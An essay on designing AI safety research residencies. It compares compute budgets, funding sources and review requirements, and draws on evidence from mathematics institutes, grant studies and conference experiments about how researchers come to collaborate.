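The MATS winter 2027 fellowship lasts twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April, and pays a stipend of $6,400 a month. Fellows in technical subjects also get up to $16,000 a month for compute. Over twelve weeks, or about 2.75 months, each technical fellow costs up to $17,600 in stipend and $44,000 in compute. A cohort of 30 technical fellows would cost up to $1.85 million in stipends and compute, of which $1.32 million (71%) would be compute.

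The calculation leaves out the housing, meals and travel that MATS also covers, and fellows may not spend their whole compute allowance. If housing, meals and travel cost $4,000 a month, which is only a guess, compute's share falls to 61%. If fellows also spent half of their allowance, compute's share would be about 43%, still more than the stipend's.

MATS gave its summer 2026 fellows $12,000 for compute over twelve weeks, or about $4,300 a month, and raised the allowance to $8,000 a month for its autumn fellows.

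| Cohort | Stipend per month | Compute per month | Compute as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | about $5,400 | about $4,300 | 44% |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | 62% |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | $6,400 | up to $8,000 | up to 56% |
| Winter 2027, technical | $6,400 | up to $16,000 | up to 71% |

The maximum compute budget rose almost fourfold between the cohort that started in June 2026 and the one that starts in January 2027. This is probably partly because researchers now use AI agents to write code and run experiments, so they need compute even for projects that don't involve training a model. Non-technical fellows, who study subjects such as policy, now get more compute than technical fellows did in the June cohort. A compute budget set two years ahead, as the Newton Institute sets its themes, will very likely be wrong.

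The mathematics institutes were not set up to cover such a cost. The Newton Institute spent £199,000 on computing and printing in 2023–24, about 3% of its total expenditure. That is roughly £160 for each month a person spent there, and the MATS maximum is well over fifty times as much. An institute that wants to host experimental safety research would therefore need a new source of money beyond its present budget.

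Theorists need much less compute. Many of the talks at Sydney's programme on AI safety were about mathematics that needs little more than a blackboard. But some of MAISI's visiting mathematicians will probably want to run experiments. If MAISI gave thirty professors the MATS maximum for a semester of four and a half months, compute would cost $2.2 million, more than a fifth of its initial $10 million.

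A shared compute pool is probably better than equal allowances, because needs are uneven. Suppose a residency with 30 people sets aside $8,000 per person per month, or $240,000 in all. Ten of them could spend $16,000 each, and the other twenty would still have $4,000 each. The MATS Residency sets no cap in advance and provides compute according to research need. This appeals to applicants, but the residency then has to predict its largest cost without knowing what people will propose. A residency would be wise to ask applicants for an estimate and hold back a reserve.

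Companies can reduce compute costs by giving credits for their own models, as OpenAI does for its fellows. Credits are useful for studying how a model behaves, but they generally don't give access to its internals, so they are little help with interpretability. They also tempt researchers to study the donor's models rather than the ones that matter most for the question.

### The Simons Foundation's grants in autumn 2026

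Mathematics has begun to get money of this kind. In October the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic that combines cash and resources. EconoTimes reports that the two companies will provide AI tools and computing to researchers the foundation supports. The foundation will choose recipients through a proposal process, and the money can pay for workshops, conferences and other activities. One purpose is to develop standards for reviewing results that AI helped to produce. The announcements give OpenAI's share, $5 million, but not the other partners' shares or the split between cash and credits, so an institute can't tell how much of the money could pay for visitors' housing.

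Some mathematicians dislike the effort. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the Association for Human Mathematics said, according to Euronews. A residency that accepts money from the effort may therefore find it harder to attract some of the people it wants.

The Simons Foundation opened a separate call, *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), four days later on 19 October, and gave institutes six weeks to apply, until 1 December. According to the foundation's *Targeted Grants to Institutes*, its regular grants go to established institutes with a physical space and will not provide the main support for running or founding one. If the new grants follow the same rules, they could help an existing institute such as Fields add a programme, but could not pay for a new institute such as RESI to open.

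In November the Simons Foundation announced a $70 million effort to create more than 120 early-career research posts across New York for scientific discovery that uses AI (*New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York*, 2026). That is up to about $580,000 per post, so the posts probably last several years. They are not safety posts, but many of the people a safety residency would recruit could fill them. A residency that offers a new PhD three months at $6,400 a month will have to compete with several years of steady pay.

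## What residents are asked to do

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton does not require its Members to produce anything by the end of their stay, while AI safety training programmes usually expect a paper or something similar from their fellows. MATS also reviews each of its Residents about every twelve weeks. People have argued since the 1930s about whether freedom or pressure produces better research, mostly from anecdotes. The best evidence is a comparison of biologists under two kinds of funding.

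### Flexner's case for leaving people alone

In his last year as the Institute's director, Flexner argued in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939) that most of the great discoveries that later proved useful came from people who were only trying to satisfy their curiosity. His main example was radio. When George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, told him that Marconi was the most useful scientist in the world, Flexner replied that Marconi had added only the last technical detail. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the equations behind radio waves in 1865, Heinrich Hertz had later detected the waves, and neither had any use in mind.

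Flexner concluded that no administrator can direct researchers towards important discoveries, so the best policy is to let them alone. He admitted that this would free "some harmless cranks" and waste some money, but he thought the gains from a few people like Pasteur made the waste trivial. He didn't try to measure the gains or the waste. He chose his examples because they had succeeded, so they can't show how many curious people found nothing. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* raises doubts about the claim by advocates of freer funding that modern grants could not have supported Max Planck. Planck took twenty years to reach his great problem, but he knew along the way what he could be working on and could have explained it to a review panel.

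Flexner's Institute had no faculty meetings, committees or routine, and Members had the same freedom as professors. When a Harvard professor who had a stipend to come to Princeton asked what his duties were, Flexner replied, "You have no duties—only opportunities." Another visitor, a mathematician more than ten years past his PhD, had found it hard to keep up with the literature. He left after a year with two unwritten papers in his head and expected the benefit to last five or ten years. His year would have counted as a failure in a programme that required a paper by the end of the stay.

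Flexner worried more about overwork than idleness, but he relied on careful selection. He said that people without ideas would not be at home at the Institute, which he described as a paradise for scholars who had "won the right to do as they please".

His historical examples are good evidence for letting residents choose their problems, but they are little help in deciding whether residents should have no other work. Michael Faraday, another of his heroes, started as a laboratory assistant and ended up running the laboratory. Paul Ehrlich, who developed ways of staining blood cells, began experimenting with dyes as a medical student with a course to pass. Both followed their own questions while they had other duties.

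### Feynman's and Hamming's objections

The physicist Richard Feynman saw the Institute while he was at Princeton in the 1940s and thought its freedom was a trap. *The Dignified Professor* (Feynman and Leighton, 1985) describes research as a mixture of short periods when ideas come easily and longer ones when they don't. Teaching is a nuisance in the good periods, but in the bad ones it gives a researcher something useful to do. Without it, "a kind of guilt or depression" sets in and makes the block worse. Students' questions can also revive problems that a professor gave up on years ago. The Institute's professors had no students and no contact with experimenters, so Feynman thought that they stayed stuck once their ideas ran out.

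Feynman's own career only partly supports this. The block he describes came while he was teaching at Cornell. He wrote a sentence or two about a problem on gamma rays, couldn't get any further, and spent his time in the library reading the *Arabian Nights*. He later realised that preparing good lectures had taken far more work than he noticed at the time.

Two things unrelated to teaching then happened on the same day. The Institute offered Feynman a special professorship, half of it at Princeton University so that he could teach. The offer seemed so far beyond his abilities that he decided he had no responsibility to live up to what other people expected. Bob Wilson, the head of his laboratory at Cornell, also told him that the university took all the risk when it hired a professor. Within a week Feynman saw someone throw a plate in the cafeteria and worked out for fun how it wobbled. That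 led him back to the problems for which he won the Nobel Prize.

The story therefore supports Flexner's view that researchers should choose problems without asking whether they are important, even though Feynman disagreed with him about duties. It also suggests that a residency's director could easily copy the practice of telling residents early on that the programme carries the risk of failure, which may make it easier for them to start. But residents will believe this only if it is true, and it isn't if one bad review can end their salary.

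Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, said in *You and Your Research* (1986) that the Institute for Advanced Study "has ruined more good scientists than any institution has created", judging them by their work before and after they arrived. He blamed fame first, because famous scientists feel they must work only on great problems and so stop planting the "little acorns" that great work grows from. He also argued that the working conditions people want are often not the best for them. Cambridge physicists did some of their best work in what were practically shacks, and Hamming began to make computers write programs because Bell Labs would not hire enough programmers for him.

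Comparing people's work before and after an appointment is a poor test of the Institute, because it appoints people at their peak. If the quality of a scientist's work in one decade has a correlation of 0.5 with its quality in the next, someone three standard deviations above average in the first decade would be expected to be only 1.5 above it in the second, wherever they worked. This effect would produce the pattern Hamming described, of people who were superb before they came and "only good afterwards", even if the Institute did no harm. He also believed that mathematicians and theoretical physicists do their best work young, which would produce the same decline.

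A fair test of the Institute would compare its Members with similar researchers who went elsewhere, but nobody seems to have published one. Borjas and Doran come closest to testing Hamming's point about fame, by comparing Fields Medal winners with contenders of similar standing. The two groups published at similar rates until the award, after which the winners' output fell, partly because they began to explore unfamiliar subjects. This gives Hamming some support, though a residency in a new field might benefit from people who want to explore unfamiliar subjects.

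The Institute's supporters also rely on selected cases. Its director, David Nirenberg, told Town Topics that earlier scholars' achievements can give today's visitors a sense that extraordinary work is possible there (*Three 2026 Fields Medalists Highlight IAS' Unique Research Environment*, 2026). That may well be true for many visitors, but Feynman found the same reputation absurd and impossible to live up to.

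Both critics were also mainly talking about permanent professors. A Member who comes for a year returns to students and colleagues afterwards, so a period without duties is much less risky. But a block as long as Feynman's could easily use up a three-month stay.

### Evidence from long grants

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding the life sciences. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its investigators great freedom to experiment. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and deliverables agreed in advance, and they are hard to renew after a project fails.

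Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators with scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, because HHMI chooses outstanding people and the average NIH grantee would be a poor comparison. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records made an HHMI appointment more likely (propensity-score weighting). They then compared how much each group's output changed after the date of appointment, which removes any constant difference in ability between the groups.

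HHMI investigators produced 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also produced 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, and they moved into new topics more often. This is what one would expect if the funding led researchers to take more risks, and it means a funder who wants more highly cited papers has to accept more failures.

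The study has serious limits as a guide to residencies. HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and its selectors may have seen promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. It also gave them more money and prestige, and the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of tolerating failure. The investigators ran established laboratories and kept their university posts, whereas many AI safety researchers have neither. HHMI still reviewed them about every five years, so the study compares gentle, infrequent reviews with stricter ones and cannot show what happens without reviews. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

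Later work suggests that a longer grant alone may not be enough. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham asked a nationally representative sample of American academics how a hypothetical grant of randomly assigned size and length would change their research. Nature reports that the grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million over two to ten years. Longer grants made respondents more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. Larger and longer grants both made researchers less concerned with speed, but all the effects were small. Respondents were also very unwilling to accept less money in return for more time. They may behave differently with real grants.

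The result on tenure matters for AI safety because few people in the field have tenure. A professor on leave at MAISI can risk a semester that produces nothing. An independent researcher with two years of funding will soon be thinking about the next job, and may choose a project that is likely to succeed even if the residency would fund one that might well fail.

Reviewers can further discourage risky research. Greenblatt (2022) analysed 103,164 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015 and measured risk in four ways, including how far investigators had moved from their own earlier work. Riskier grants were less likely to be renewed. Panels that see some results before deciding whether to continue funding, as MATS's reviewers do, may well have the same bias.

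### From no duties to a required paper

Constellation's Visiting Fellowship is one of the less demanding programs. It has no compulsory activities, and its published terms don't require any output. Its stated aims are only to help fellows make intellectual progress and strengthen their networks. Most fellows bring their existing work with them, which probably solves the problem Feynman described, because they always have ordinary work to do when ideas run out.

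By contrast, training fellowships, including OpenAI's, usually require a substantial output. MATS plans some of its fellowship's empirical projects so that each produces a paper, a set of evaluations, an open-source tool or a technical report by the end of the programme. Applicants for these projects must also explain how the work would reduce the risk from the most advanced AI systems, not just whether it could be published. The commitment is normally 40 hours a week for twelve weeks, though MATS's *Frequently asked questions* allows 20 hours a week for exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities.

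Fellows have twelve weeks, with a paper due at the end. A fellow who spends five weeks on an idea that fails has seven left to find another, test it and write it up, so mentors have good reason to suggest projects that will almost certainly work.

### How the MATS Residency reviews its Residents

The MATS Residency lies between these two. Residents choose their own research but have to show evidence of progress at regular intervals. MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard* describes the procedure:

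1. Within two weeks of arriving, each Resident agrees an Individual Onboarding Plan with the Residency's staff. It sets the dates of the research blocks and covers office arrangements, support and, where relevant, ethical approval. Residents follow their own timetables, not a shared calendar.
2. The Resident works through a research block, typically of twelve weeks. On the Bridge track, newcomers begin with an orientation week and a "Translation Sprint", and the first block can be as short as six weeks in urgent cases. From the second block, Residents on the Anchor track check in with a peer every two weeks.
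3. At the end of the block, the Resident submits a Milestone Package, which summarises the work, the evidence it produced and the objectives for the next block.
4. A Research Evaluation Panel of MATS staff and the programme's advisers reviews the package. It looks for evidence that reviewers can examine, so a written update is not enough by itself.
5. The staff give the Resident feedback and decide what support the next block needs. Advisers may also recommend whether support should continue.

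Some tracks have extra reviews. People on the Incubation track attend a Funding Evaluation Workshop after the first block. Anchor Residents who are making strong progress after a year have an Independence Pathway Review, which guides their second year. After the Residency ends, everyone gets four to eight weeks of light support to finish remaining work.

A package is a much gentler requirement than a paper, because it can contain a negative result or half of an argument. MATS says it doesn't want "some arbitrary cadence of writing" to interfere with Anchor Residents' concentration, and it describes advisers as "a resource, not a line of oversight". But Residents still write a package at the end of every block, and the advisers sit on the panel that reviews it. Because advisers can recommend ending a Resident's support, they do have an oversight role. Residents may therefore hesitate to tell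 them about a serious doubt, when advice would be most useful.

The number of reviews depends on the length of the stay. A six-month Residency has two full blocks, so only the first review can change much. A two-year Residency has eight, with seven reviews before the last block. If each review had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good project to have stalled, and one such judgement were enough to end it, the project's chance of surviving all seven would be:

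0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

More than half of the good projects would end early. MATS doesn't publish a rule for ending support, and its practice may well be far more forgiving. If a project ended only after two bad reviews in a row, about 95% of good projects would survive. The real gain would probably be smaller because the same panel is likely to repeat its mistakes. The extra block would cost about $36,000 to $66,000 in salary for each project that had stalled, plus compute. That seems a reasonable price for not ending good projects early, especially since safety researchers agreed so little when Baig and colleagues asked them to judge proposals.

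For the Incubation track, MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* asks applicants for a plan covering their first 90 days, including the evidence that would make them revise, pause or stop the project. The other tracks could copy this safeguard. People can answer more honestly before they have spent months on an idea, and the plan gives the panel a better basis for judgment than how impressive the latest results look.

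### Matching the demands to the resident

A residency needs to ask the least of experienced researchers who arrive with a project. They have already shown that they can work alone, and a good panel would mostly confirm what they planned to do. A conversation every three months with someone who knows the subject, with no formal decision attached, is probably enough. Following Feynman's argument, the residency could also offer them optional ordinary work, such as teaching newcomers or checking a colleague's proof, for the weeks when their own project is going badly.

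Newcomers usually gain more from a required output, because they need something to show the next employer and a deadline can stop them from reading about the field indefinitely. The output should be small enough to finish even if the first idea fails. Replicating an existing result is often a better first project than writing an original paper, because the newcomer can learn where a method fails without also having to invent one.

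Problems with slow feedback need a different kind of review. Someone looking for the right mathematical definition of a safe system may have nothing to test for nine months. If a panel asks for results after three, the resident will either apologize for having none or switch to an easier problem. The panel could instead ask which definitions the resident has rejected and why, which someone who is thinking hard can usually answer. Six-month blocks would suit such work better than twelve-week ones.

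Funders who expect powerful AI soon have the strongest case for frequent reviews, since a year spent on a dead end may be a large part of the time they think is left. But if a project can't produce evidence for nine months, reviewing it at three and six months only adds paperwork. These funders would do better to choose projects that can fail quickly and review them often.

### Signs that the arrangement isn't working

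Residents with too much freedom drift. The clearest sign is that a resident's description of the project hasn't changed in three months, because real work nearly always changes it. Another is that the resident keeps starting projects and dropping them at the first difficulty. Empty desks are a weaker sign, since some people work best at home. The remedy is usually a conversation or a smaller problem. A formal review may well add to the guilt that Feynman described.

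Too much pressure leads residents to choose low-risk projects, a problem that is harder to notice because everything seems to be going well. Residents may set objectives for the next block that they have already met, or divide one result between two packages. They may also stop mentioning the risky idea that got them admitted. A director could look for this by counting failures. Thirty residents on twelve-week blocks would submit about 120 packages a year, and if every package met its objectives, the objectives were almost certainly too easy. The HHMI investigators produced more flops as well as more hits, so a residency whose projects never fail is probably paying for work that its residents could have done anywhere.

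## Getting residents to work together

Residents who arrive with their own projects can easily spend the whole stay on them and barely talk about anyone else's. Abrahams wrote that many participants at the Newton Institute have not met before and some may not realise how other people's research relates to their own. Mathematics institutes address this with practices such as first-week tutorials and shared meals. Most of these practices are based on custom, but researchers have tested some of the ideas behind them, mainly on biomedical scientists and at conferences.

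### Tutorials in the first week

A programme on one theme can still bring together people who use different methods and have different words for the same thing. The Simons Institute addresses this with a "boot camp". SAT Live's *Simons institute Theoretical Foundations of Computer Systems Boot Camp* (2021) advertised five days of tutorials to acquaint participants with the key themes of a programme on computer systems. The first morning began with a two-hour tutorial, which is long enough to define terms and work through an example, steps that an ordinary research talk usually skips.

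The Newton Institute uses the first weeks similarly. In 2019 it ran a six-month programme on computing solutions to differential equations, which describe how quantities change. One community worked on equations with a single variable, usually time, and another on equations with several, such as time and space. Both were designing algorithms that preserve special features of the equations, but they had worked separately for 25 years. According to the Isaac Newton Institute's *Annual Report 2019-2020*, the first workshop consisted of tutorials and surveys from each group, so each side had to teach the other.

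A one-month programme the same summer, on the Wiener–Hopf method for solving equations, began with a week of courses taught by experts in pure mathematics, applied mathematics and numerical analysis. A week of conference talks followed, and the last two weeks were for informal collaboration, discussion of funding and study groups on particular topics. A quarter of the programme is a lot of time for teaching, but the courses came early enough for people to use what they learned.

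Teaching only at the start leaves out people who arrive later. Participants in Newton programmes stay about a month on average, so most of those at a six-month programme probably miss the opening. The organisers of a 2019 programme on complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers, dealt with this by attaching masterclasses to each of their three workshops, some on the background and others on the latest techniques.

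### Workshops and neighbouring programmes

Workshops give a programme structure. They bring in visitors with news and possible collaborators, and they set a date by which residents need something to say. The Newton Institute's building usually holds up to 70 mathematical scientists, and about three times as many in a workshop week. The differential equations programme used its second workshop to introduce people from other areas to the problem of solving Einstein's equations by computer. Its last workshop, in Edinburgh, brought together the themes that had emerged since July.

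That programme ran alongside the one on complex analysis, and the two held a joint seminar every month. The Isaac Newton Institute reports "fruitful discussions on common interests" between them. It also credits the differential equations programme with three immediate breakthroughs, one of them a mathematical justification for a method of studying how molecules turn light into motion, but it doesn't attribute any of them to the joint seminar. The organisers may have scheduled the seminar because sharing a building gives people the chance to meet but doesn't ensure that they do.

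### Meals, buildings and mentors

A daily tea or shared lunch gets people out of their offices at the same hour. Someone with a half-formed question can then ask it without booking a meeting or admitting in an email that they are stuck. This works only if most people come, so the hour has to be fixed and the food or company good enough to draw them.

A building's design can help residents work together. The Newton Institute's building has open areas for group discussion and smaller, more private offices for quiet work. It also has over 130 square metres of blackboards, nearly two square metres for each person when 70 people are there. Other people can read a blackboard in a shared space and join in, which is much harder with a notebook or a laptop.

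Shared spaces work best for confident people who already know some of the others. Assigning each newcomer a senior person, as Princeton does for its von Neumann Fellows and postdocs, gives them at least one person to ask. Participants in the complex analysis programme also organised networking sessions for early-career researchers and for groups under-represented in mathematics.

### Working groups that return

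A working group is a small group that meets, often repeatedly, to study one question. At the Santa Fe Institute, repeated visits serve much of the purpose that a long stay serves elsewhere. A group might use its first meeting to agree on the question and divide up the work. The members then go home and bring data, a proof or a failed attempt to the next meeting.

Working groups that meet for a few days at a time suit people who can't leave their jobs for a term. Five four-day meetings, which can be spread over two years, take each member away for 20 days in total, less than the average stay at a Newton programme. The weakness is that between meetings members return to their other work and have less time for the group's question. Somebody, usually the leader, therefore needs to have chasing the others as part of their job. The leaders of RESI's planned working groups will probably have to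 do this.

### What AI safety programmes do

Constellation relies mainly on weekday lunches and dinners, which it describes as natural opportunities for fellows to discuss research. It also hosts regular talks and helps people make connections within their fields. More than 100 researchers work on its focus areas.

Because fellows need to come in only about three days a week, they can easily miss one another. If two fellows each picked three days out of five at random, they would both be in the building on 1.8 days a week on average. If everyone came on the same three days, they would overlap on all three without coming in more often. Constellation could ask people to come on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays, for example, and keep the rest of the week flexible.

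Iliad has the closest thing to a boot camp. Its autumn 2026 fellowship began alongside the September round of its taught course, the Intensive, in the same London office, and fellows could drop in on the lectures. The November Intensive overlapped with the fellowship's last weeks, so fellows could use the first course to fill gaps in their knowledge and the second to meet newcomers to the field. But because the lectures are optional and meant for other people, they don't give all the fellows a common starting point as a week of tutorials would.

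Neither organisation says it took these practices from a mathematics institute, so they can only be called similar. Neither has an obvious counterpart to the monthly seminar between two themes, partly because neither divides its fellows into themes.

### A randomised trial at Harvard

The best evidence on whether organised meetings create collaborations comes from an experiment at Harvard Medical School, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. In early 2012, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues turned a grant competition there into an experiment. The school offered up to fifteen grants of $50,000 for new uses of medical imaging, and everyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events.

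The researchers randomly assigned the 402 participants to breakout rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters about their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Each poster gave a research question, why it mattered, and what the research needed to succeed, in at most 300 characters per answer. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details. Pairs from the same room and pairs from different rooms therefore had the same written information and differed only in their chance to talk.

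Of the pairs who had shared a room, 0.28% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who had attended on the same night in different rooms. Ninety minutes of conversation raised the rate by 75%. Boudreau and colleagues think it did so because partners are otherwise hard to find. People need to know what someone is working on now, whether they have time and whether the two of them would get on, and they can learn little of this from a website.

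The effect was small in absolute terms. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, about eight more than would have done so anyway. The margin of error on the increase runs from 4% to 112%, and the simplest analysis is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs no higher than the others.

The gain was clear only among pairs in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists, whose chance of applying together rose from 0.35% to 0.94%. Placing two people's posters side by side made no detectable difference, which suggests that organisers needn't worry much about seating plans for a single evening, though seating may matter more over three months.

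### Six years later

Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, tracked the same scientists' publications from 2013 to 2018. Participants had worn electronic badges that recorded when two people stood face to face, so the researchers could also tell who had talked to whom. About a quarter of the badges failed, which left 306 scientists and 15,817 pairs.

On average, pairs who had shared a room wrote no more papers together than other pairs, but the effect varied with how much their clinical areas overlapped. Pairs whose areas partly overlapped published about 0.2 more joint papers each if they had shared a room. Pairs in the same area published about 0.13 fewer, and pairs in unrelated areas were unaffected.

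Two people could overlap partially if one had a project spanning two areas, such as neurology and endocrinology, and the other worked in one of them. Such pairs made up only 1.9% of the total, or about 300 pairs, and perhaps 80 of those had shared a room, so a few prolific partnerships could have produced much of the gain.

Lane and colleagues' main estimates are larger. They estimate that a conversation led to 1.2 more joint papers for partly overlapping pairs and about one fewer for pairs in the same field. They used the random room assignments to isolate conversations that happened by chance, since people who seek each other out may have collaborated anyway. This is a standard method, but for same-field pairs who talked, the model predicts minus 2.2 citations of each other's work over the six years, which is impossible, so the direction of these effects is more believable than their size.

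Lane and colleagues suggest that the fall in citations between people in the same field may come from rivalry, but they also point out that two people who discover they are doing the same thing have a reason to choose different topics. This could benefit a funder who wants a field to study a wider range of questions. If two residents find in their first week that they planned the same experiment, one of them can do something else.

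The two studies seem to disagree, since people in the same field gained most in the grant competition but lost in the longer run. Lane and colleagues attribute this to the grant deadline. Applicants had about a month to write a proposal, so they chose partners who needed little explained to them. People with complementary skills needed longer to find a joint project. A training fellowship that requires a paper within twelve weeks is closer to the grant competition, so it will probably produce collaborations between people who were already alike.

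### A cancelled conference

In August 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before its start because a hurricane was approaching. The programme was already public, so anyone could see who would have met. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin used the cancellation to measure how a conference affects collaboration.

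The researchers compared later co-authorship among people on the 2012 programme with that among people on the programmes of the three previous years. To account for anything else that might have changed in 2012, they subtracted the change over the same period at a similar conference, the Midwest Political Science Association's, which went ahead as usual. Their data covered 17,467 academics.

About 15.6% of people in the sample later wrote a paper with another participant. Cancelling the conference lowered this chance by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%, mostly by reducing collaborations between people at different institutions. Campos and colleagues found no clear change among colleagues from the same institution, who could meet without a conference. In the full sample, the cancellation also roughly halved the chance of working with someone who had presented on the same theme, though this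 result was weaker among the people who were certain to have attended. Sharing a session made no difference.

The cancellation did not noticeably change how many papers people published. Those who lost a chance to meet a co-author in New Orleans seem to have found one elsewhere or worked on something else. Joint papers by people who had been due to attend appeared in journals ranked five places lower on average, so the new partnerships may have been worse. A conference therefore mainly changes whom people work with and perhaps how well the partnership turns out.

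The study covers political scientists at a meeting with about 3,000 presenters, a very different setting from a residency where thirty people share a kitchen. It is more relevant to workshop weeks, when residents meet outsiders they would not otherwise meet.

### A week in the same place

Gordon Research Conferences are closer to a residency. Between 80 and 150 scientists spend a week at a remote site, living in student dormitories and eating together. There are no parallel sessions, and the afternoons are for informal activities. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) studied 1,254 people who attended fifteen of these conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995, and matched each with one or two researchers who had similar interests and publication records but hadn't attended.

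Attendees who had never worked with anyone else at the conference had 9.4% more collaborations with other attendees afterwards than the comparison group. Those who already had a collaborator there had 19.5% more. Their overall number of collaborations rose by only 2.1%, which could easily be due to chance. As with the political scientists, the meeting affected whom people worked with more than how much they collaborated.

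The size of these effects depends heavily on the method. People who go to a conference may already be looking for collaborators, so Chai and Freeman replaced actual attendance with attendance predicted from distance to the venue, career stage and similarity to the typical attendee. For people with no earlier ties, the estimated effect was an increase of 9.4% with this step and more than tenfold without it. The step is open to question, because career stage probably affects how much people collaborate whether or not they attend.

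Among attendees, researchers within ten years of their first publication were 64% more likely than senior researchers to form collaborations with others at the conference. This makes sense, since few people know a junior researcher's work. The finding gives some support to pairing junior and senior people, though nobody at these conferences assigned the pairs.

Chai and Freeman also interviewed 18 life scientists. One, a French epigeneticist, had heard about microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, at a train station on the way to a conference, well before anyone had published on them. In fast-moving fields, such early news may be as valuable as a new co-author.

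### Talks and repeated meetings

iSchools' *Knowledge Diffusion at Academic Conferences* measured learning by counting citations. It studied people who had marked the talks they liked in a conference scheduling tool. Some of those talks clashed with others they also wanted to hear. People later cited papers from talks without a clash about 50% more often than papers from talks they couldn't attend. A sizeable part of this came from people learning things they hadn't planned to learn. This is the nearest thing to causal support for tutorials and seminars, although citing a paper is a much weaker sign of learning than being able to use its method.

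*The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* studies the NIH's grant review panels. Scientists who served on a panel together cited each other more for up to ten years afterwards, and the effect grew with the number of times they had met. The timing of panel service is largely unrelated to reviewers' research plans, so this is a fairly good test of whether meeting caused the increase.

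The finding that more meetings lead to more citations suggests that familiarity matters, as well as simply being aware of each other. That is some reason to pay for bringing the same working group back four times. But the panel members met to judge other people's proposals, so the study doesn't show that a returning group writes better papers.

### Meeting online

Travel and housing cost so much that the organisers of any residency should consider what they could do online. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied Scialog, a series of meetings at which scientists form new teams, and concluded that the interactions organisers prescribe determine which teams form. *Are conferences worth the time and money* (2022), an article from Northwestern, where several of the researchers worked, reports that it made no difference whether the meeting was in person or virtual.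 Three of the six researchers worked for Research Corporation for Science Advancement, the foundation that runs Scialog, so they were partly assessing their own meetings.

The result is plausible for meetings where organisers decide who talks to whom, since a video call can reproduce an assigned discussion fairly well. It is less likely to hold for tea or a chat after a seminar, because people don't meet by chance online. Facilitators may also matter. According to Research Corporation for Science Advancement (2025), the group is now studying how facilitators affect who speaks, and whether women speak less or face more interruptions.

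The Newton Institute had to try working online in 2020. In April, Abrahams asked the organisers of past programmes on epidemiology to propose one on the pandemic. They wrote the proposal and it passed review in a little over three weeks, instead of the usual two and a half years or more. The programme began online on 5 May. One of its organisers and two of its participants sat on the scientific group advising the British government, and all three later received honours for their work on the pandemic.

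The pandemic programme had an urgent question and drew on people the institute already knew. Boudreau and colleagues argue that forming a collaboration depends heavily on meeting in person, but carrying it out does not. The programme fits this distinction well. A residency could apply it by spending most of its travel money on the first weeks, when people are still strangers, and letting established groups work partly from home.

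### How far the findings carry over

Most of the evidence comes from large groups. Harvard's medical system has more than 11,000 faculty members, and most of those who might work together will never meet. A residency of twelve people has only 66 possible pairs, and everyone will know everyone else within a week or so. A structured session probably adds little, because nobody has to search long for a collaborator.

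Thirty residents make 435 pairs, so if the Harvard result applied exactly, a 90-minute session would raise the expected number of joint projects from 0.7 to 1.2. If all the residents worked in the same area, it would rise from 1.5 to 4.1. The starting figures would be much higher in a residency, because people stay for months and selectors choose them partly to fit together. Even an extra half a project is worth the 45 hours of residents' time that the session takes.

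Constellation is large enough that finding collaborators is hard. A new fellow who wanted half an hour with each of 100 researchers would need 50 hours, and will mostly talk to whoever sits nearby at lunch. A poster session each quarter, when the new fellows arrive, would be worth trying. The organisers could use the three Harvard questions unchanged.

Biomedical researchers often need a partner's patients, samples or equipment, while theorists need mainly time and a blackboard. Two mathematicians might therefore find it easier to start a project together, but also easier to work alone. Machine-learning researchers, like biomedical researchers, compete to publish first, so two residents with the same idea may become guarded. Much AI safety work appears in blog posts or code, which a count of joint papers would miss.

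All this evidence is also limited to what is easy to count. *Who Talks to Whom?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, notes that large datasets of informal conversations are scarce because workplaces are private. Conversation over tea may be the most valuable thing a mathematics institute offers, but nobody would have the data to show it.

### Do meetings join people who are already alike?

The Harvard session helped people in the same clinical area most, and the political science conference mainly helped people who shared a research theme. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs who applied for a grant together at Harvard also worked in the same hospital. The conference did more to connect people from different institutions, and Campos and colleagues found that conferences made co-author networks less closed, because people found partners outside their usual circle. A conference therefore seems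 good at connecting people who study similar things in different places, but neither meeting clearly helped people with little in common.

This is a reason to expect only modest results from mixing subjects. A residency that brings together a cryptographer, a philosopher and a neuroscientist can expect good conversation but shouldn't count on joint papers. It could encourage more collaboration by recruiting a few people who already work in two of its subjects, like the scientists whose projects spanned two clinical areas. Someone who has published on both complexity theory and machine learning can explain each field to residents from the other throughout the semester.

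### Choosing the devices

| Device | Best evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Short structured sessions | Randomised trial at Harvard | More joint applications, but no average gain in joint papers |
| Workshops with outside visitors | Cancelled political science conference | Different and perhaps better partners, with no clear gain in output |
| Groups that meet repeatedly | Timing of service on NIH panels | More citation of each other's work |
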